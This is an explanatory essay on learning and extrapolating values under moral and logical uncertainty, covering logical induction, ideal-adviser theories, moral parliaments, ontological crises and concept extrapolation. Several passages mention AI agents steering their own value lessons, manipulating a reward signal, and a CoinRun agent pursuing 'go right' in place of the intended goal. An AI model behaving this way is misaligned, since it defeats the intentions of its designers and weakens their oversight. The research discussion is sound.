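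Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of ignorance. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. His theorem on the value of evidence concerns perfect reasoners, who already know everything that their values imply and so cannot learn anything from an argument.

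Garrabrant and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with one who runs a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which she will buy or sell the share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Each day a slow process of proof establishes more theorems, traders place orders, and the reasoner sets new prices.

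Suppose she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever. A trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, each share he buys for 50 cents is immediately worth $1, so his winnings grow without limit although he only ever risked a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. They call the reasoner a logical inductor if no trader can do this using a strategy that a computer could work out reasonably quickly. ("Reasonably quickly" means in polynomial time: the computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

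"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day the algorithm includes more trading strategies, combines them into a single trader, and looks for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. The strategies have to respond smoothly to prices, so if the trader would buy at one price and sell at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

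The prices often become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had reason to believe the next one even if its proof was far beyond him. Where there is no useful pattern, a logical inductor relies on frequencies. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

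### What this offers a model of moral argument

Suppose the woman is now certain that fish feel pain. Her principle implies that a painful fish supper is worth either 0 or 0.9, but she hasn't worked out which. Beans are still worth 0.7. If she puts the chance that the answer is 0 at 20%, she values the fish at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and orders it. A friend then takes her through an argument that the answer is 0. She can't find anything wrong with it, so she raises that chance to 50%, which lowers the value of the fish to 0.45, and she orders beans. The next day she notices that one step used "suffering" in two senses. She lowers the chance to 30%, which raises the value of the fish to 0.63, so she still prefers beans. She has had good reasons to change her mind, even though she has learned nothing new about fish and her principle is the same.

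The comparison with Hardy and Ramanujan also helps explain how trust can be reasonable in moral argument. If the friend's earlier arguments have held up under careful checking, the woman has some reason to believe his next conclusion before she has followed every step.

The market can show that a set of moral opinions is inconsistent, too. Take a man who is 90% confident of each of these claims:

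- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

At most two of these three claims can be true. If the man prices a share in each at 90 cents, a trader can sell him all three for $2.70. Together the shares will never be worth more than $2, so the trader is sure to gain at least 70 cents, even if nobody ever finds out which claim is false. To avoid this, the man must lower his prices until they add up to $2 or less, but he can't learn from the market which price to lower.

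Logical induction is a weaker guide to moral learning than the analogy suggests. Its guarantees mostly concern the long run, which may be very long. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could ruin all of a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day and it would still satisfy the definition. The method also needs a process that eventually proves what follows from the axioms. Nobody has written down a person's moral principles in a formal language, and there is no agreed list of moral theorems that grows each day.

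The price a logical inductor gives each sentence eventually settles, because a trader could exploit endless swings by buying low and selling high. The price of a theorem settles at $1, while the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove settles strictly between $0 and $1. The definition doesn't determine the exact price, so two logical inductors with the same axioms may settle on different ones. A settled opinion therefore doesn't prove that there was an answer to find. If a person's principles leave a question open, she might reach a steady opinion on it without discovering anything about what her principles imply, however long she thinks.

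### Reflective equilibrium and ideal advisers

The man with the suit could try to reach reflective equilibrium. In this method, named by John Rawls, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. The man could become consistent by keeping his judgement about the drowning child and his view that the cases are alike, and concluding that he ought to give away his money. He could also become consistent by deciding that there must be a relevant difference after all, even if he can't say what it is.

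Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for a person, or what she should value, is whatever an improved version of her would want. Ord's summary of Yudkowsky is a simple example, in which the improvement is full information. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a wide range of such views in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The improvements he considers include vivid imagination, consistency, freedom from bias and long debate among copies of oneself. On the version he is interested in, the adviser's attitudes make things valuable relative to the person she advises, rather than just reporting what is already valuable.

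Carlsmith describes several people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would donate the money if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Cindy wants to raise the world's average well-being, but would prefer to raise the total if she knew the odd consequences of caring about the average. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't.

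Only Alfred is making a simple mistake about means and ends. Denny already knows that his money would save lives, so the idealisation has to count vivid imagination as an improvement rather than a distortion. Harriet has one desire about her colleague and another about her own desires, and the idealisation has to favour the second. Carlsmith suspects that ideal-adviser views appeal to readers partly because they confuse cases like Denny's and Harriet's with Alfred's.

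He contrasts human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular part of its design. Someone could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check that its goal had stayed the same. But nobody would need an ideal adviser to say what Clippy values, because anyone could read the goal in its design. Human beings have no such part to inspect, and for them the idealisation is supposed to produce something that serves as a utility function. Nobody can therefore test the procedure by asking whether it preserved a function they already had.

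### When the order of arguments matters

Suppose a man accepts any argument that convinces him unless its conclusion conflicts with something he has already accepted. One argument would convince him that it is always wrong to hurt an animal for a meal. Another would convince him that he may always keep up his family's traditions, which include a fish supper on Fridays. He knows that the fish suffer. If he hears the argument about animals first, he gives up the Friday supper and rejects the argument about tradition. If he hears the argument about tradition first, he keeps the supper and rejects the argument about animals. His views end up consistent in both cases, but they differ even though he has heard the same two arguments and knows the same facts.

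The man's method lets an early conclusion block a later one, so his final view depends on the order in which he reaches his conclusions. Mathematicians can prove theorems in any order, because an early theorem never prevents them from proving a later one as long as the axioms are consistent. The man's method also undermines the separation between beliefs and the mapping from beliefs to values, because the same beliefs can lead to different values unless the mapping also takes account of his history.

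Carlsmith thinks that even very thorough idealisation might be path-dependent. A man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca, make new friends, and end up with values he would never otherwise have had. A fully informed version of him would eventually read every book and have every experience, but the order might still shape his values.

Some experiences that change a person's values also change how he judges that change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who might call it brainwashing before reading it would say afterwards that it had given him insight. To decide whether an ideal adviser would have read the novel, one needs a way to tell insight from corruption, and Carlsmith finds problems with each of the obvious candidates.

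Full information is the most natural candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on a person's own attitudes, but facts alone don't determine which of her desires Harriet should favour, or how much weight the man with the suit should give a simple principle against a strong intuition. A fully informed version of a person might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This adviser says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms Carlsmith could understand.

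A person could instead choose the procedure she now favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about everything else, and her choice might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather. If her present choice settled the matter, she also couldn't be wrong about it. Yet if following her favourite method meant giving up something she loved, she might reasonably doubt the method.

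The remaining option is to use the procedure that her ideal adviser would choose. That is circular, and Carlsmith points out that a procedure can easily meet this condition. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might be delighted with the procedure that made her that way. One commenter on his essay suggested proceeding by small steps, with the person approving each step before taking it. This seems sensible for the first few steps, such as getting more sleep before making a decision. But Ord's example of Mary at 20, 40 and 60 shows that a series of approved steps can still lead to a result the person would have rejected at the start.

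### Whether the answer was fixed all along

If an agent has a fully specified utility function, each outcome has one value, whatever order the agent hears arguments in, so path dependence in its conclusions is a sign of error. If it works out the value of a fish supper twice and gets 0 by one route and 0.9 by the other, at least one calculation is wrong, just as it would be if two people added up the same bill and got different totals. The agent then has reason to look for the mistake.

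The man with the Friday supper may be in that position without knowing it. If the two later versions of him met, one might show the other, by standards they share, that he had dismissed an argument too quickly. If they would always come to agree this way, his starting values fixed the answer, and the order of the arguments only made it harder to find. If they still disagreed when each understood the other perfectly and neither could find a mistake, his starting values probably left the question open. But there is no obvious point at which to stop checking. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself reviewing each step for a thousand years, and sees no reason why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

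Even if it was an open question whether serving fish was wrong, the view the man would reach after each order of arguments was still fixed. But he couldn't work out the answer from this at the start, only that he would say yes if he met one friend first and no if he met the other. A defender of the fixed answer could pick one order as the correct one, but Yudkowsky accepts that this choice is itself a moral judgement. If the man's starting values don't determine that choice, adding it changes those values.

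Yudkowsky suggested that an AI working out someone's values should consider all the possible orders of the arguments together and see how far the results agreed. Even ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, but the results might agree about a great deal. Carlsmith likewise thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If almost all of them would reject a life of torturing cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about other things. On this view, a person's values can be fixed on some questions and open on others, and she can make discoveries and errors about the fixed parts in the way Yudkowsky described.

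On the open parts she is closer to the self-predicting calculator. Whichever view she reaches will look right to her, and no standard she began with contradicts it. Carlsmith concludes that at such points people have to create their values by choosing, and cannot simply discover them. He also holds that a person may reject her idealised self even if every idealisation procedure leads to the same one. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend would still be free to refuse to follow that self.

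The stronger claim is harder to accept if every path leads to the same conclusion, because the friend would then judge his refusal an error however he reflected. But even the weaker claim is a problem for anyone who wants to write down a person's utility function. A complete function must give a value to the Friday supper. If the man's own values don't supply one, whoever writes the function has to choose it for him, perhaps without noticing, by deciding which argument he hears first.

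## Uncertainty about which values are correct

Value learning is one way to avoid choosing a person's values for them. The agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each.

### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described an agent of this kind. It gives each possible action a the score

Σₕ P(h | e, a) Σᵢ P(uᵢ | h) uᵢ(h)

and takes the action with the highest score. The symbols have these meanings:

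- e is the agent's record of everything it has done and observed so far.
- h is a complete history, past and future, that might result.
- P(h | e, a) is the probability of that history, given the record and the action.
- u₁, u₂ and so on are the candidate utility functions, and uᵢ(h) is the number that candidate i gives to the history.
- P(uᵢ | h) is the probability that candidate i is correct, given all the evidence in that history.

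For each history, the inner sum averages the candidates' numbers, giving more weight to more probable candidates. The outer sum then averages these averages over the histories that might follow the action.

As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the weights are the ones the agent would have if that future came to pass, not the ones it has now. A plan to ask for advice before acting therefore gets credit for what the advice would teach. (For the same reason, an agent that can influence its own lessons may want to steer them, the problem Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out to solve.)

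### What moral inquiry is worth

Suppose a mayor has to choose between a fish farm and an orchard. She knows all the relevant facts, including that the fish would suffer, but she doesn't know whether their suffering matters morally. She has a credence of 0.7 that it doesn't (the human-only view) and 0.3 that it does (the animal view).

| | Human-only view (0.7) | Animal view (0.3) | Expected value |
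|---|---|---|---|
| A: fish farm | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| B: orchard | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learn the correct view, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

If she has to choose now, she plants the orchard. If she could first learn which view is correct, she would build the farm if the human-only view was correct and plant the orchard otherwise. Her expected value would then be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so moral inquiry is worth up to 2.8 to her.

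Less reliable advice is worth less, as with the tests for fish pain. An adviser who identifies the correct view 90% of the time would raise her expected value to 7.74, so his advice is worth 1.74. Advice that is right only 70% of the time is worth nothing to her.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply this method to larger decisions. They imagine a foundation with $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns against cages for laying hens. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. The campaigns would spare 380 million hens one year each in a cage. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that sparing the hens has no value, but gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

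Given her current credences, the campaigns are worth 38,000 healthy years, so she chooses malaria prevention. But if the 1% view is correct, they are worth 3.8 million healthy years, 3.7 million more than the malaria grant. Learning whether that view is correct is therefore worth 1% of 3.7 million, or 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through malaria prevention. An answer from a philosophical literature that was right 90% of the time would still be worth about $2.3 million. The credences are invented, and the calculation gives the most she should pay for an answer, not what the inquiry would cost.

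The usual rule for moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average value across the moral theories one finds credible, weighted by one's credence in each. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) found a case where an agent following this rule should not learn which theory is correct, even when the information is free.

In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or gamble it on a coin toss that pays 96 or nothing. The gamble is worth 48 under ordinary expected utility theory, but only 24 under a theory that permits aversion to risk. Rita thinks each theory is equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which is. Asking the oracle and then choosing is worth 40 under the ordinary theory and 22 under the risk-averse one, for an average of 31. The gamble's average is 36, so under the rule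 she should not ask.

The rule goes wrong because it uses each theory to judge cases in which that theory is false. The same mistake would make learning look worse to the mayor than planting the orchard right away. Under the human-only view, learning and then choosing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Under the animal view, it is worth 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 6 = −12.2, because she would probably end up building the farm. The average, weighted by her credences, is 2.5, far less than the 6 she gets from planting the orchard without learning first.

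Russell fixes this by using each theory only for the cases in which it is correct. Rita's oracle is then worth 40, and the mayor's inquiry is worth 8.8 again. Dewey's formula already works this way, because it gives the animal view no weight in a history where the mayor learns that the human-only view is correct. But Russell also shows that, in general, a preference for learning the answers to normative questions is inconsistent with a preference for learning the answers to empirical ones. The mayor avoids this conflict because she is uncertain only about the value of outcomes, not about whether to maximise expected value.

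These calculations require a list of the possible answers. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider someone who expects reflection to reveal distinctions she hasn't yet thought of. For example, the mayor might realise that the orchard could have nets that trap birds or not. If she comes to value it at 4 with nets and 8 without, and had thought the two versions equally likely, her old value of 6 was their average. She can now choose the version worth 8.

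London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from such reflection is always positive, whereas Good's theorem about factual evidence guarantees only that it isn't negative. Their result is stronger because they assume real uncertainty about what reflection will reveal, so the probability that the two versions turn out exactly equal is zero. They also assume that reflection is free, and that the agent's present value for an option equals the value she expects it to have after reflection. Someone who expects reflection to corrupt her would reject that last assumption.

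### Comparing the scales

The mayor's calculation assumes that one unit of value on the human-only view equals one unit on the animal view, but a utility function has no natural unit. If she divides both of the animal view's numbers by ten, the farm is worth −2 on that view and the orchard 0.6. The rescaled numbers represent the same moral view, but the expected value of the farm is now 6.4 and that of the orchard 4.38, so she builds the farm. The value of learning the correct view falls from 2.8 to 0.78. The zero points matter less, because adding the same amount to both options on one view leaves the gap between them unchanged.

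It is often unclear what would make one choice of units correct. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare. Someone who concludes that the two matter equally could make them equal by either raising the value of animal welfare to the human level or lowering the value of human welfare to the animal level.

Whether equality between humans and animals raises the value of animals or lowers the value of humans makes a large difference to someone who is unsure whether to eat chicken. In the book's deliberately simple example, eating chicken is worth 99 on ordinary morality and a vegetarian meal is worth 10. If equality raises the value of animals, eating chicken is worth −9,900, and the vegetarian meal is the better choice for anyone with a credence in equality above about 0.9%. If equality lowers the value of humans, the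 required credence is about 98.9%. MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two different moral theories, and say that how much credence each deserves is largely a matter for moral argument.

Some moral theories may not fit on a common scale. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, ask how to compare eating pork on a theory that absolutely forbids it with eating something else on a theory that adds up pleasures and pains. Other theories only rank options and don't measure how much better one is than another. Even where a common scale exists, a theory with very high stakes can dominate, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If someone gives a tiny credence to the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that view could control most of her decisions.

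One response is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, for example by giving their values the same variance. If the mayor did this using only her two options, the gap between farm and orchard would be the same size on both views, and she would follow the human-only view because it is more probable. But she would be ignoring the fact that far more is at stake on the animal view. Newberry and Ord add that such methods can conflict with other principles of rational choice.

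### What stays fixed

Although the mayor may change her mind about fish, Dewey's formula gives her a single utility function that never changes. Write

w(h) = Σᵢ P(uᵢ | h) uᵢ(h).

The score of an action is then Σₕ P(h | e, a) w(h), which is ordinary expected utility with w as the utility function. For the mayor, w(h) is 10 if in history h she learns that the human-only view is correct and builds the farm, −20 if she learns that the animal view is correct and builds it anyway, and 1 if she builds it without learning anything. These numbers are fixed before she starts her inquiry. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* similarly combines ethical theories that share a scale into one reward function.

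Such an agent keeps learning as long as it meets evidence that favours one candidate view over another. It may become almost certain of one view, or the evidence may run out first. If every remaining observation is equally likely on both views, the mayor's credence in the human-only view stays at 0.7, and she keeps choosing orchards.

The agent can't correct a mistake in its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, or in its rule for updating them. If the correct view has a prior probability of zero, no evidence will raise it. A bad updating rule can do as much damage. Suppose the mayor hears the same sermon in favour of the human-only view three times, but treats each hearing as a separate test that is right 90% of the time. Her odds on that view rise from 7:3 to about 1,700:1.

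A designer could also make the agent uncertain about its rule, so that it might discover that repeated sermons count only once. But the agent would then need a further rule for deciding what counts as evidence about rules, and the two together amount to a single, more complicated rule. The designer can make such errors less likely, but the agent will always have some starting point that it cannot revise.

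### Desire as belief

The mayor's uncertainty about values is a state of belief, but Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If a rational person's desires always matched her beliefs about what is good, she could learn what to want the way she learns anything else. In 1988, the philosopher David Lewis argued that a precise version of this idea, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis, conflicts with standard decision theory.

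Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, set out a simple form of his argument. Let V(A) be the strength of an agent's desire that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Å be the proposition that A would be good. The argument goes as follows:

1. According to the thesis, V(A) = P(Å).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Lewis's critics call this assumption Invariance.
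3. The thesis should still hold after the agent learns A, when her credence in Å is P(Å | A).
4. It follows that P(Å | A) = P(Å), so A and Å are independent.
5. Ordinary learning can destroy that independence, so the thesis cannot keep holding as she learns.

For the last step, let A be "the council will plant the orchard" and Å be "the orchard would be good". Suppose the mayor gives each a probability of 50% and treats them as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. Her credence that the orchard would be good is now two thirds, but her credence that it would be good, given that the council will plant it, is still one half.

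Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V measures how welcome the news of A would be, and news that someone is already certain of has no value to her. Suppose a world with the orchard is 20 units better than one without it, and getting no news has a value of 0. If the mayor thinks the orchard has a 50% chance, news that the council will plant it is worth +10. At 90% it is worth only +2, and once she is certain it is worth 0.

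Lewis thought Invariance had to hold for possibilities described in complete detail, because a complete description would include what is good. On his view, if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer it for ever, their suffering would be good, whatever anyone now believes about pain. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument relies on propositions that describe their own goodness, and that someone can believe in goodness without accepting such propositions.

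They reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. One can be 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, and also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The thesis would then require a credence of about 190% that saving both would be good.

The problem disappears if goodness comes in degrees. On a thesis due to the philosopher John Broome, a rational person desires A in proportion to how good she expects the world to be if A is true:

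V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ means that the world is good to degree i. This has the same shape as the inner sum in Dewey's formula. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the worlds that count as good to degree i can change as the agent learns. The ranking of worlds need not change, because only the neutral point from which she measures them has moved.

An agent can therefore learn what to desire by updating its beliefs about goodness, without violating decision theory. This does not establish that desires are beliefs, because the thesis requires only that a rational person's desires match their beliefs about goodness. People who think that goodness depends on desires can also accept the thesis.

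### What counts as evidence about values

MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" to mean anything, including experiences, arguments and intuitions, that should change a person's degree of belief in a fundamental moral claim. For a value learner, an observation is evidence for a view only if it is more likely when that view is correct than when it isn't.

Suppose the mayor watches fish suffocate on a deck and is horrified. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, her horror supports the animal view only if she would have been less likely to feel it had fish suffering not mattered. A sceptic could argue that evolution and upbringing would have produced the same horror either way, so her credence should stay at 0.3. The realist might answer that people learn about morality through reasoning, as they learn mathematics. A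 sound argument would then be better evidence than a strong feeling, but this answer doesn't explain why people's moral reasoning tends to lead to the truth.

Anti-realists can more easily explain the evidence, but it may be evidence about something else. If what is right for the mayor depends on what she would want after careful reflection, her horror is evidence of what she would want. A machine could learn a person's values in the same way, by watching what she does. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as finding a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a machine could pursue it better than they can.

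To do better than people, the machine has to know which of their actions are mistakes. A man who eats fish every day and says that he shouldn't may be too weak to follow his values, or he may be saying what his friends want to hear. His behaviour fits both explanations, but they lead to opposite conclusions about his values. One commenter on the essay doubted that people could describe the standard for what counts as a mistake. Someone replied by suggesting that the "true" utility function be replaced with one that encodes the best actions for the best possible universe, but the commenter found this just as obscure.

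Some anti-realist views leave less room for moral uncertainty. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, not beliefs, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with being unsure about morality. An attitude can be strong or weak, but the mayor needs two separate measures, one for how bad the fish farm might be and one for how sure she is that it is bad.

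Error theorists hold that moral judgements are beliefs but that nothing is good or bad. If the mayor represented this possibility with a function that gave every outcome the same value, the function would add the same amount to the expected values of the farm and the orchard. She would then choose as if one of her other views were correct, however probable she thought error theory was.

### A parliament of moral theories

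Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a way to act under moral uncertainty that doesn't need a common scale for comparing moral theories. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) develops the idea using the mathematical theory of bargaining.

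Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her most probable theory, with a credence of 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. In a moral parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, most delegates would strongly oppose the pie and a few would strongly oppose the clams. None would mind the curry much, so they would probably choose it. A theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous, which reduces the danger of fanaticism. One drawback is that, with three options, the parliament may favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

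A more serious problem is that the delegates may see no point in moral learning. Suppose the mayor's parliament has 70 delegates for the human-only view and 30 for the animal view. They can't find a compromise, so they hold a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes. The farm has a 70% chance and the orchard 30%.

Now an oracle offers to reveal the correct view, which would then receive all the seats. If every delegate uses the mayor's credences, each expects a 70% chance that the human-only delegates will hold every seat and build the farm, and a 30% chance that the animal delegates will hold every seat and plant the orchard. These are the same chances as in the lottery, so the prospect is worth 8.8 on the human-only view and −12.2 on the animal view, with or without the oracle. No delegate would give up anything to hear the answer, although the mayor earlier calculated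 that it was worth 2.8.

Harry Lloyd replied in an online discussion that the delegates should not share the mayor's doubts, because each is supposed to be certain of the theory she represents. The human-only delegates would then expect the oracle to guarantee the farm, raising their expected value from 8.8 to 10. The animal delegates would expect it to guarantee the orchard, raising theirs from −12.2 to 6. Both groups would give something up to consult the oracle. Like Russell's repair, Lloyd's approach uses each theory only on the assumption that it is correct.

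The reply also works for weaker evidence, but it makes the delegates overconfident as a group. If they consult the adviser who is right 90% of the time, the human-only delegates expect to hold about 88 of the 100 seats afterwards, and the animal delegates expect to hold about 72.

This helps less if the majority always wins. The human-only delegates can then build the farm without the oracle, so they have no reason to give anything up for an answer they are already sure of. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate as if a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. The majority would then support the inquiry, but only because its delegates were mistaken about how their votes would count.

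## Fitting old values to new concepts

The mayor's two moral views differed about what matters, but both used concepts she already had, such as fish, farms and suffering. An agent can also discover that the concepts in its utility function don't describe the world well. Its utility function may then be undefined for some outcomes it now thinks possible.

Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products. Suppose a shopper values natural jam at 1 and any other jam at 0. Every natural jam she has met was healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and every other jam was none of these things. Then she finds a jam that engineered yeast produces in a clean factory. It is healthy and non-polluting, but not traditional. Write h, t and c for healthy, traditional and clean, each equal to 1 if a jam has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Her values for all the old jams fit the formula

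U = αh + βt + γc

for any weights α, β and γ that add up to 1. If only health matters, the new jam is worth 1. If only tradition matters, it is worth 0, and with equal weights it is worth 2/3. Nothing she has bought before favours one answer over another.

Armstrong suggests falling back on associations like these, because "healthy" still makes sense in many cases where "natural" does not. That gives the shopper three usable concepts, but doesn't settle how much weight each should get. He also suggests looking at the reasons behind a preference. Some opponents of genetic modification would accept selective breeding that produced the same crop, because they object only to the technique. Others distrust any redesign of a plant on that scale and would reject both.

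### De Blanc's translation method

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be well defined. For example, a programmer might give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

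An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its sensor readings, which remain the same kind of thing under any theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc's method translates the old utility function into the new model. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions move the world between states, sometimes with random results, and each state produces a sensor reading. De Blanc wants the translation to depend on how the states behave and not on their names.

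Take an agent that controls a heater. In its old model the room has two states, cold and warm, worth 0 and 1. Pressing a button switches between them, and a thermometer shows which one the room is in. In the new model there are two kinds of warm room. When the agent turns the heater on, it burns cleanly 90% of the time and leaks carbon monoxide 10% of the time. The thermometer can't detect the leak, and pressing the button again makes the room cold in either case. The method then works as follows:

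1. Choose a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It may give probabilities instead of a single match. Here φ matches cold with cold, and both clean heat and leaking heat with warm.
2. Choose a map ψ from the old states back to the new ones. Here ψ matches cold with cold, and warm with clean heat (90%) or leaking heat (10%).
3. Use each model to predict the other. To predict what the button does to a cold room in the new model, translate the room into the old model, press the button there and translate the result back. This gives clean heat 90% of the time and leaking heat 10% of the time, which is correct.
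4. Check that matching states produce the same sensor readings.
5. Adjust φ and ψ until the total error in steps 3 and 4 is as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ matches it with.

In symbols, step 5 minimises

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, A contains the probabilities of the sensor readings, and 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they agree.

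For the heater, every term is zero, so no other pair of maps could do better. The agent now values clean heat at 1, leaking heat at 1 and a cold room at 0. Anyone who wanted the room warm for the sake of the people in it would much prefer the cold room to the leak. The method misses this because it compares only how the states behave, and the old model doesn't record why warmth was valuable.

The method can also give contradictory answers. Suppose the thermometer is broken and shows the same reading in every state of both models. A reversed map then has zero error too, because pressing the button still switches between warm and cold. This map matches the new cold room with the old warm one and both kinds of heat with the old cold room, so the cold room is worth 1 and heat is worth 0. The names of the states would show which map is right, but the method doesn't use them. A computer search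 could find either map, depending on where it started.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns there are five squares. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change would improve. The best one matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. It matched the new middle square about equally with the two old inner squares.

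The even split makes no difference to that agent. But if it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the middle square would be worth about 0.5 to it, only because that square resembles two old ones equally. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires the agent to have the same sensors and possible actions in both models, and it takes too much computation for large models.

### Extending a concept

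Armstrong's later work starts from concepts and the reasons people have for using them. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a person whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Defining death as brain death preserves more of what people had meant by the word, though the definition would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

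Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases where conditions change so much that an old concept no longer works. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They call this value extrapolation when someone's values depend on the concept.

Some concepts have one obvious successor, some have several, and some have none. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that the concept of energy before relativity has a clear continuation after it. The old idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics.

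His favourite moral example is the path from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He accepts that votes for women seem to contradict what the writers intended, but he sees the path as fairly straight. He also thinks people who abandoned the idea of legal equality and rebuilt something from their basic feelings about fairness might end up with something quite different. If so, the path may look straight partly because people already know where it led.

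Extending a concept has moral consequences when people value what it describes. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers whether people who can't form new memories can be truly happy. A psychologist who decides that they can't has only classified their condition. But the paper points out that an agent that pursues happiness and reaches the same conclusion will be willing to sacrifice these people's good moods to its other goals.

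### When several goals fit the past

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) studies the shopper's problem in a simple video game. The researchers trained an agent to collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. When the researchers moved the coins to random places, the agent kept going right and ignored them. It still got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but mostly by accident, since a program that only moved right got it in 55.5%.

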